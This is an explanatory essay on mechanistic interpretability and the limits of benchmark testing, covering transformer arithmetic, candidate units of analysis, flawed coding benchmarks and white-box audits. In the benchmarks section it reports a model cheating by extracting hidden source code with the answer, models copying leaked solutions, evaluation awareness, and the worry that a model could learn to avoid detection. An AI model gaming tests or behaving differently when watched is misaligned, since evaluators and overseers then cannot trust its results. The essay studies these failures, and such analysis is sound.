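# Why large language models are hard to understand as black boxes, and what a basic unit of a neural network would have to be

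## How a language model computes, and in what sense it is a black box

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary of words and word-pieces, the probability that it comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by repeating that calculation. Each step is ordinary arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, and an engineer who has the model's files can print any number that appears along the way. People call these models black boxes because the engineer usually cannot explain which of those numbers carry the information that a sentence is about Peru, or what in the calculation makes the model decline one request and answer another.

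Researchers call the attempt to look inside the black box mechanistic interpretability. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it as the study of a model through its internal computations, whereas behavioural study looks only at inputs and outputs. To study those computations, researchers have to decide what basic units to divide them into. Chemistry has elements and biology has cells, but neural networks have several rival candidates. The choice became a public argument in October 2026, when Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata claimed that a network's own parts can be understood as they are and that the field had misread the evidence to the contrary, but labelled the essay a working hypothesis.

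### One prompt, step by step

Our example is GPT-2 XL, a model OpenAI released in 2019, completing the prompt "The capital of Peru is". The model is tiny by current standards, but its dimensions are public and its design, the transformer, is still the basis of most language models.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a list of 50,257. Here each of the five words is one token. The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers, 1,600 in GPT-2 XL) for each token and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. The five resulting vectors are the starting state of the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to.

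GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, and each contains an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). If h stands for the residual stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ on. No block overwrites what is already there. By the end, the vector at the token "is" equals its starting vector plus 96 additions, two from each layer.

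Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention block has multiple heads that work in parallel, and each head multiplies every token's vector by three matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. To update the vector at "is", the head calculates a score for each token up to that point. It multiplies the query at "is" entry by entry with the token's key, sums the products, and divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors. A fourth matrix turns the result back into a vector of 1,600 numbers, which the model adds to the stream at "is". If the weight falls mostly on "Peru", the vector at "is" now contains information from the position of "Peru".

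The MLP block works on each token separately:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

In GPT-2 XL, the matrix W₁ has 6,400 rows, and each row defines one neuron. To compute the neuron's activation, the model multiplies the row entry by entry with h, sums the products, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function σ. In the original transformer, σ keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero; GPT-2 uses a smoother version. W₂ has one column for each neuron, and the model scales that column by the activation and adds it to the stream. A neuron is in effect a pattern to match and a vector to add when the match is good. Many newer models compute each neuron as a product of two such sums, so a neuron can be strongly active in a positive or a negative direction, called its two poles.

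After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by one more matrix to get a score for each of the 50,257 vocabulary entries, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model has learned the fact, "Lima" has a high probability. The program samples a token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the six tokens.

This account leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors before each block. Barez and colleagues also drop it from their equations, because on any fixed input a simple linear adjustment can closely approximate it. They regard the additive structure as one of the transformer's attractions for analysts, who can ask how much each block contributed to the final vector. But what a late block adds depends, through the nonlinear functions, on what all the earlier blocks added, so listing the contributions does not explain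 how any of them came about.

Parameters, also called weights, are the entries of the model's tables and matrices. GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion of them. Training sets their values, which then stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model produces while it processes a given input. For the five tokens about Peru, it produces 1,536,000 neuron activations (5 tokens × 48 layers × 6,400 neurons), in addition to the activations in the residual stream and the attention heads. Replacing "Peru" with "Chile" changes the activations from that token onward but none of the parameters.

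Olah's informal 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a neural network's parameters to a compiled computer program and its activations to the program's memory while it runs. A reader cannot understand a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Someone reverse-engineering a compiled program has no variable names, and has to work out where in memory each variable begins and ends and what it represents. Olah argues that people studying a neural network face nearly the same task, and that they can understand a parameter only once they understand the activations it connects.

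### Two senses of "black box"

The term "black box" covers two different situations. The first arises because many companies keep their models' parameters on their own servers, where outsiders can only send text in and get text back. Studying a model's internal mechanisms requires reading and altering its activations, and Barez and colleagues point out that researchers often can do neither with a deployed model. A company could remove this barrier at any time by publishing the parameters.

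A model can also be readable without being understood. Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 are open-weight models, so anyone with the hardware can download the parameters, run the model, record each activation and change it during the calculation. No neuroscientist has anything like this access to a brain. Publishing the weights makes research possible, but a person can have all the numbers without knowing what computation they amount to. A company's own staff are in the same position with a model whose weights are private.

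The reason lies in how the numbers came about. Training starts from random parameters. A program feeds the model text and compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, using as its measure of error the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Calculus then supplies, for each parameter, the direction in which a small change would reduce the error, and the program moves all of them a small step that way:

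θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error and η for the size of the step. This is gradient descent. The program repeats it an enormous number of times, and later stages of training adjust the same parameters towards other targets, such as answers that people rate highly. At no point does an engineer decide that some neuron in layer 20 will respond to the names of countries. The error measure rewards good predictions, and a layout that a person could follow earns nothing extra.

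A language model has no design document. Its training code, data and settings describe the procedure that produced it. As Barez and colleagues write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a commentary on the October 2026 debate, makes the common comparison to a plant that people grow rather than a bridge they build. It also makes a more hopeful comparison to steam engines, which engineers ran for a long time before anybody could explain how they worked. Their attempts to find out gave rise to thermodynamics.

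### Candidates for the basic unit

If the activations are like memory without variable names, the analyst has to find the variables. It helps to picture an activation vector as a point in a space with one axis for each number in the list, which researchers call activation space. They have proposed units of several kinds:

- A neuron is one hidden coordinate of an MLP block, a number to which the model applies a nonlinear function.
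- A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Most researchers take it to be a direction in activation space, that is, a fixed weighted mix of the coordinates.
- A subspace or curve is a group of directions, or a bent path through them, that represents something with several aspects or a continuous range.
- A region is a bounded part of activation space, so that what counts is where the point lies and not how far it reaches along one direction.
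- A parameter component is a part of the weights that one can separate out and that the model needs only on some inputs.

Neurons are the obvious place to start, because they are already part of the network. The function σ acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes a privileged basis, meaning that they are special directions in the space. Olah compares this to a processor that works in bytes and so encourages programs to store one thing per byte. The residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the computation unchanged, so there is little reason to expect single coordinates there to be meaningful.

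Many neurons are hard to interpret because they appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection. One neuron in an image model, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to one thing is monosemantic. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Barez and colleagues stress that this hypothesis is still unproven for large language models, and that observing polysemantic neurons is not enough to establish it.

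In *Zoom In*, an essay that set much of the field's agenda, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims based on their work on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which can be studied as small algorithms. The third is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. Olah and colleagues called these claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them to the three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann was right that the cell is the unit of living things but wrong that cells form much as crystals do.

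The essay usually treated a feature as a single neuron and turned to other directions when a neuron was polysemantic, so it did not contrast features with neurons as later work does. Olah and colleagues explained why polysemantic neurons make a network hard to study. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one at a time. Researchers who took this problem seriously looked for directions. Some have now returned to neurons, including Cammarata, a co-author of the 2020 essay, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues. The latter group's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) reports that MLP neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

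The word "feature" is itself hard to define. Olah thinks the usual definition, a meaningful property of the input that the network encodes as a direction, is too human-centred because it excludes features that people do not understand. He also rejects calling any function of the input a feature, because "car or cat" would then qualify as well as "car" does. He prefers to say that features are whatever independent units a representation decomposes into, but admits that this is fuzzy.

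Different parts of the network may also need different basic units. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, describes image models that represent "rabbit" in a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. He expects researchers to end up using subspaces for the residual stream, units close to the existing neurons for MLPs, and parameter components for attention.

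### What a basic unit should offer

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe what many researchers had hoped for as "a unique and complete list of atomic features". Others have proposed different requirements, making six in total.

One should be able to reconstruct the original activations on an input from the units and how strongly each is active. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls this fidelity. The gap between the reconstructed and original activations measures the loss.

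Completeness requires that a list of a network's basic units leave nothing out, even something that matters on only one input in a million. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, use reconstruction as a stand-in for completeness. That is reasonable, because nobody has the true list to check against, but it can mislead, because omitting something that matters so rarely hardly changes the average error. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has raised a similar worry against Cammarata. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he thinks researchers may understand some of what a neuron does and still find it hard to guarantee that they have the complete picture.

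Uniqueness means that independent searches for units, for example from different random starting points, arrive at the same list, just as two chemists who analyse table salt in different cities will both report sodium and chlorine. If the searches produce different lists, as two residents would draw different maps of their city's neighbourhoods, then each list depends at least partly on the search.

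*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates indivisibility with the example of someone who has a very small vocabulary and sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. They might coin the word "sidewalktree", which saves a word until they want to mention a tree on its own. Then they need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk part of the first. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better. But a tree also has a trunk and leaves, so a unit is indivisible only relative to a purpose. Zhang and Wang likewise call a unit atomic if the explanation at hand does not break it down further.

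A unit has a causal role if the model uses it to produce its output. To test this, researchers intervene by changing the quantity while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. A quantity can track something without having a causal role, as a speedometer tracks a car's speed but turning its needle by hand will not slow the car down. Barez and colleagues include a causal role in their definition of a feature, which has to predict that a concept is present and also affect the behaviour connected with it.

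Finally, units should be intelligible to the people who study them. A till can identify a product exactly from its barcode, but a shopper learns nothing from the stripes. Only a few units should be active at a time because, as Zhang and Wang remark, an explanation with a thousand terms is useless even if each term is clear.

Some of these requirements are easy to meet on their own. Treating the entire activation vector as one unit gives perfect reconstruction and leaves nothing out, but it teaches us nothing. The individual coordinates also rebuild the vector perfectly, because they are what it consists of. Meeting several requirements at once is harder. In tests on three open-weight models, Hu and colleagues found that raw coordinates scored high on fidelity but low on a measure of how well one can tell units apart, whereas features learned by a second network were easier to tell apart but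 rebuilt the activations less faithfully.

Zhang and Wang explain that the length of the list creates its own conflict. A list with fewer entries than the layer has concepts must either omit some concepts, which makes it incomplete, or use one entry for several, which leaves that unit without a single meaning. A list with more entries than concepts will contain unused or duplicate ones. Nobody knows the right number for any layer of a real language model, and it presumably depends on how fine a distinction counts as a separate concept. A list of the right length still wouldn't settle the causal question, since Zhang and Wang regard their criteria as necessary but not sufficient for causal use. Later layers may not use a unit that meets the criteria.

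Unlike the other criteria, intelligibility depends on the observer as much as on the network. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may identify concepts people have no word for and reuse them across many contexts. A set of units could therefore rebuild the activations, drive the output and turn up in every search, and still be unintelligible to us. What observers can interpret also changes over time. Hindustan Times reports that in 2023 Cammarata interpreted only 1.7 percent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and that with the help of modern AI tools he now reckons that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The two figures do not count quite the same thing, so they are not directly comparable, but the weights of GPT-2 XL had not changed.

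## What benchmark scores can and cannot establish

Most of what people know about language models comes from tests that ignore their activations altogether. A tester assembles a set of tasks, called a benchmark, runs the model on each one, marks the answers and reports the average. If s(x) is 1 when the model solves task x and 0 when it fails, the score on n tasks is

score = (s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(xₙ)) / n

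A benchmark score is the share of n tasks that a model solves. People usually want to know how the model would do on other tasks, and inferring that from the score works like an opinion poll. If the n tasks are a random sample from a larger population of tasks, the score estimates the model's success rate across that population, and the margin of error shrinks as n grows. For a model that solves 80 percent of 500 randomly drawn tasks, the margin is about 3.5 percentage points either way at 95 percent confidence.

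Benchmarks are seldom random samples of the tasks users care about. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of programming ability, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets a bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. A high score supports the claim that the model can fix similar bugs in similar projects, given similar tools and instructions, but does not establish that it can repair an insurer's forty-year-old payroll system.

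### What a clean test record allows

Sampling also limits what a tester can say about rare failures. Suppose a model handles 1,000 test requests without a single one. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The largest p that still leaves a 5 percent chance of it is given by

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/1,000 = 0.3 percent

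Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 clean trials, the true rate may well be zero, but the evidence is also compatible with a rate of 0.3 percent, which would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need about three million clean trials and a reliable way to notice a failure in any of them.

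The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests. Someone trying to get past a model's safeguards does not choose requests at random. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that tests of inputs and outputs have proved unreliable at finding failures such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards) and backdoors (behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger). A backdoor triggered by one odd phrase could go undetected through three million ordinary requests.

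### Same answers, different workings

A tester can easily try every possible input on a small enough network, though not on a language model. The results from small networks show that even a complete record of right answers can fail to show how the network produces them.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Their clock had 59 hours, so there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. They compared a standard one-layer transformer with a version whose attention weights were fixed, so they did not depend on the input. Both networks reached 100 percent accuracy using different methods.

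In both networks, training arranged the vectors for the numbers 0 to 58 around circles. On one such circle, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w is 2πk/59 for some whole number k. The standard transformer multiplies the coordinates of its two input vectors, using the trigonometric formulas for adding angles, to get the point at angle w(a + b). Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm, after earlier work by Nanda and others. The network with fixed attention instead takes the midpoint between the two vectors. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on, which requires absolute values but no multiplication.

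The two algorithms give each candidate answer c a different score:

Clock: Q = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: Q = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum. The extra factor in the second formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks when a and b lie nearly opposite each other. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums differ. The Pizza network avoids this problem by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues left it with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent.

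A tester who saw only the final answers could not have told the networks apart. Seeing the scores as well might have raised suspicion, because the Pizza network's score for the right answer depends on the distance between the two inputs. For stronger evidence, Zhong and colleagues measured how the scores respond to small changes in each of the two input vectors. Under the Pizza algorithm the two responses should match, and their average similarity was 99.37 percent in the network with fixed attention and 33.36 percent in the standard one. These two algorithms are not the only possibilities. Only about a third of all the one-layer transformers the group trained had circular embeddings, and the group left a detailed analysis of the rest for later.

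How different the two methods are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examines one of the Pizza networks and finds that each cluster of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, with the clusters together singling out one. A Clock network does the same. Both are then approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions. Two cars with different engines are both internal combustion vehicles, and a mechanic still needs to know which engine is under the bonnet. (A single network can also admit several explanations of its internals, which is a separate difficulty.)

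*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) offers a more disputed case. Each of its networks takes a pixel's position and returns that pixel's colour, so running the network over every position draws a picture that is a complete record of its behaviour. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking the ones they liked over many generations. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into a standard layered form. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull, and its picture looks identical to the original.

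The networks are very different inside. Each neuron's activation, plotted across all positions, forms a small picture. In the bred network, these pictures are symmetric from an early layer, and distinct neurons represent the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained copy, the two halves of the skull match only in the final output. Changing a single weight in the bred network might widen the mouth or close one eye, while changing one in the copy smears the image. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation "fractured entangled representation", meaning that it computes in several places what it could compute once, and mixes together things that should be independent.

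One objection is that the copy may be orderly along directions other than its individual neurons, which is a small version of the problem of choosing basic units. Kumar and colleagues reply that the disorder persists when they look along the main directions of variation in the activations, and when they change all the weights together in random directions. The second check is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on how anyone divides up the activations. But this is a position paper about a few tiny networks, and those on one side of the comparison had a very unusual training history. It extends its argument to language models by analogy, with thin evidence. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers three times out of three, but when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese, it answered ten instead of nine all three times. This fits separate adding mechanisms for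 different kinds of object, but it also fits a single mechanism that some words disturb. Kumar and colleagues expect larger models to make fewer such errors, though not necessarily to be more orderly inside.

Someone who only wants correct answers doesn't need to understand the mechanism that produces them if the network is fixed and a tester has already tried the same inputs. It matters when developers train the model further or users give it inputs unlike those in the test, because the model's behavior then depends on the mechanism.

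### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

So far the scores themselves have been accurate. In practice they often aren't, and coding benchmarks supplied two embarrassing examples in 2026.

The best result on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI, which had created this version of the test, wanted to know whether flaws in the test explained the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. The most common flaw, found in 35.5 percent of the problems, was a test that required a particular way of writing the solution. In one problem, the hidden tests import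 a function called get_annotation, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix fails unless it happens to use that name. In another 18.8 percent of the problems, the tests checked for functionality that the problem description never requested.

Because OpenAI picked problems that were hard for o3, the 59.4 percent figure can't be used as an estimate for the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems. If those are nearly impossible to solve by fair means, a flawless programmer would score about 84 percent, barely above what the leading models had already reached.

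Faulty tests lower benchmark scores, while contamination, the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data, raises them. OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one of these, the model's written reasoning included the fact that a parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software, a detail the tests required but the task didn't mention. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the wording of the task and the corrected line of code.

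OpenAI advised everybody to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the advice later that year after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Software agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the public set. Human engineers, five to a task, found 249, or 34.1 percent. The faults they found included tests that were too strict, tests so lax that an incomplete fix would pass, and instructions that were misleading or left out requirements.

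The best models' pass rate on the public set had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If only 72.6 percent of the tasks were sound, a model at 80.3 percent must have passed a fair number of broken ones. Lax tests explain some of these passes, but they were the main fault in only 4.1 percent of tasks by the agents' count and 9.4 percent by the engineers'. In the other broken tasks it passed, the model seems to have met requirements it hadn't been given. It may have guessed them from the surrounding code or found the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' own records of past changes.

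### The software around the model

A benchmark score always measures a model together with a harness, the program that gives the model each task, controls how much of the earlier exchange it receives, and collects its answers. Changing the harness can change the score more than switching to a new generation of models does.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the goal and the rules by experiment, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 percent on the same games with a harness that uses OpenAI's own facilities. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets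 a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows too long.

These facilities mattered more than the model's reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent on the second harness, 34 points above its best result on the first. OpenAI had found the same effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

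Which score is the right one depends on the question. OpenAI argues for testing models with the settings customers get. It has an obvious interest in the answer, but the argument is reasonable, since human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. ARC Prize wants a uniform interface so that it can compare companies, and it now publishes both results with labels. Comparisons become misleading when the labels are dropped. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, then compared that figure with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, which is still an enormous gain.

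The marking scheme can matter even more. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarises their ability with a time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR had to decide what to do with such attempts, and calculated the horizon in three ways:

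| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each rule has a defect. Counting cheating attempts as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have managed the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it never did. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a horizon of this length, and makes the interval too wide to be useful. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It based its judgement that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had shared, and on the general trend.

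### Models that recognise a test

Testers can repair a faulty task or report which harness they used, but evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, is harder to address. A model with this ability might behave well because it detects that it is being tested, or behave badly because it infers that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model, in several wordings, which kind each record was. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen evaluation record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The results ran from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and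 Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

In these measurements, every judge rated records produced by Claude models as more like real use than those produced by other models, apparently because of their style. Which model wrote a record accounted for 11 percent of the variation in the judges' scores, and Li and colleagues propose a correction for this. They also stress that they asked the models directly, so their figures are an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly.

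To measure how often models recognise tests without being asked, researchers read the reasoning that models write out. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model said it was being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Such figures are a minimum for how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1 percent of the time, but their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of it.

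This is a worse problem for the rule of three than a small sample, which a tester can fix by running more trials. If a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a trial, even a million clean trials are little evidence of how it behaves in real use. How often that happens is still unclear. Li and colleagues measured whether models can tell trials from real use, but leave open whether they act on the difference.

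### The case for testing from outside

Behavioural testing is still useful despite these failures. The mistake was reducing a model's behaviour to a single number, and people discovered it by examining the behaviour more closely. OpenAI's auditors read bug reports, test code and the models' attempts. Its engineers worked out the harness problem by watching GPT-5.6 Sol struggle, and METR caught the cheating by examining what the model had done. None of these discoveries required anyone to interpret the model's activations.

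*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of access and evidence in AI auditing, argues that an auditor must at least be able to query the model. Queries produce concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, work whatever its internal design, and are easy to repeat. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is true of each individual query, since the same model with the same input and settings has the same probability of giving each answer. The guarantee does not cover untested inputs, and evaluation awareness makes it harder to assume that the model would behave the same way on them.

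Behavioural testing also has no ready substitute. A company that wants to know whether its model can write working code has to ask it for code and run it. No analysis of features or neurons yet predicts the result well enough to replace that test, and any analysis proposed as a replacement would itself need to be checked against the model's behaviour.

### What access to the inside adds

Casper and colleagues argue that this minimum is not enough. Besides black-box access, they distinguish white-box access, which includes the ability to train the model further, and outside-the-box access, which covers surrounding information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Their table of methods shows that an auditor with white-box access can do everything a black-box auditor can, and more. It is less clear how much the extra methods contribute, and this varies from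 one method to another.

Two of these methods address the weakness of sampling. In a gradient-based attack, the auditor uses the same calculus that trains a model to find changes to a prompt that would make a forbidden answer more likely, and so can search for a rare failure instead of waiting for one. In fine-tuning, the auditor trains the model a little further to see whether an ability that had seemed absent returns. Both methods can show that a danger exists, but finding nothing does not prove that the model is safe. Neither requires the auditor to understand what any part of the network does, so this part of the argument does not depend on one's view of interpretability.

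Documents would be more useful than weights for investigating other problems. A list of training data would be a more direct check for contamination than having one model question another for 15 turns. Examining activations would not have revealed that a hidden test requires the name `get_annotation`.

Casper and colleagues also expect interpretability to give stronger assurances about a model's knowledge and capabilities, and they compare black-box auditing to judging software without reading its source code. This comparison makes looking inside a model seem easier than it is, because people write source code for other people to read, while a model's weights are closer to the compiled program in Olah's analogy.

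Interpretability has made some progress since 2024, for example on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Nguyen and others (2025), cited by Li and colleagues, trained a linear probe (a weighted sum of activations) that separated tests from real use in Llama-3.3-70B using only the residual stream. In other studies that Li and colleagues cite, including work at Anthropic, researchers strengthened or removed directions connected with test awareness while the model ran, and its behaviour on safety tests changed. A score cannot supply this information, which suggests that recognising the test affected the models' results and gives an auditor a way to estimate how a model would act without that recognition. However, the auditor still has to infer the effect from the model's behaviour and trust that the chosen direction represents awareness of being tested and little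 else.

Outsiders cannot run such experiments on most leading models, so Li and colleagues designed their benchmark around questions that anyone can submit through a company's public interface. Developers often refuse further access for security reasons. Casper and colleagues propose a compromise in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the developer's machines but cannot copy the weights.

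METR had more access to GPT-5.6 Sol than usual, including its raw reasoning and OpenAI's reports of incidents inside the company, under an agreement that let OpenAI review what METR published. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misbehavior. METR writes that it might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. It says that ordinary testing before release cannot rule this out, and that doing so would take deep access to internal systems. This seems to mean access to a company's training and monitoring as well as its models' activations.

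## Why billions of readable parameters are hard to analyse

An auditor with full access to a model's weights and activations still has to analyse them. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Alibaba, has more than five times as many. The model card reproduced in Hugging Face's *Qwen3 32B FP4* lists 32.8 billion parameters and 64 layers, and ApX, a website that collects model specifications, lists 25,600 neurons per MLP block, for a total of 1,638,400 neurons.

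Reading all the parameters of a 33-billion-parameter model at one per second, without stopping, would take about 1,040 years. Studying each of its neurons for ten minutes would take one full-time employee over 130 years. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of neurons, because n neurons form n(n − 1)/2 pairs and about n³/6 triples.

| | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
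| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 32.8 billion |
| MLP neurons | 307,200 | 1,638,400 |
| Pairs of neurons | 47 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| Triples of neurons | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ | 7.3 × 10¹⁷ |

There may be even more things to describe than there are neurons. Qwen3-32B computes each neuron as a product of two quantities, and either can be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) found that in neurons of this kind, the four combinations of signs sometimes have quite different functions. If every neuron needed four descriptions, the model would need 6.6 million.

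### Large systems that are easy to understand

A large system can be easy to understand if one rule covers many of its parts, or if its parts have little to do with each other. A multiplication table up to 1,000 × 1,000 has a million entries, and anyone who knows the rule can check any of them. A telephone directory has no such rule, but it is easy to use because its entries are independent, so a misprint in one leaves the rest intact. Size alone therefore doesn't explain why a model is hard to analyse, although Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

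Neural networks can have structure that allows a much shorter description than a list of their weights. Zhong and colleagues used a short trigonometric formula to describe a network trained on clock arithmetic, and the formula has far fewer symbols than the network had weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that single weights appear interpretable in transformers whose training forces most weights to zero. Each remaining weight has few others to combine with, unlike the weights in ordinary language models.

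A model can also use different mechanisms for similar statements. Jeffrey's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model used different mechanisms for "bananas are yellow" and "bananas are red". An analyst who had worked out how the model handles the true statement could not have assumed that it handles the false one the same way.

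### Parts that matter only in combination

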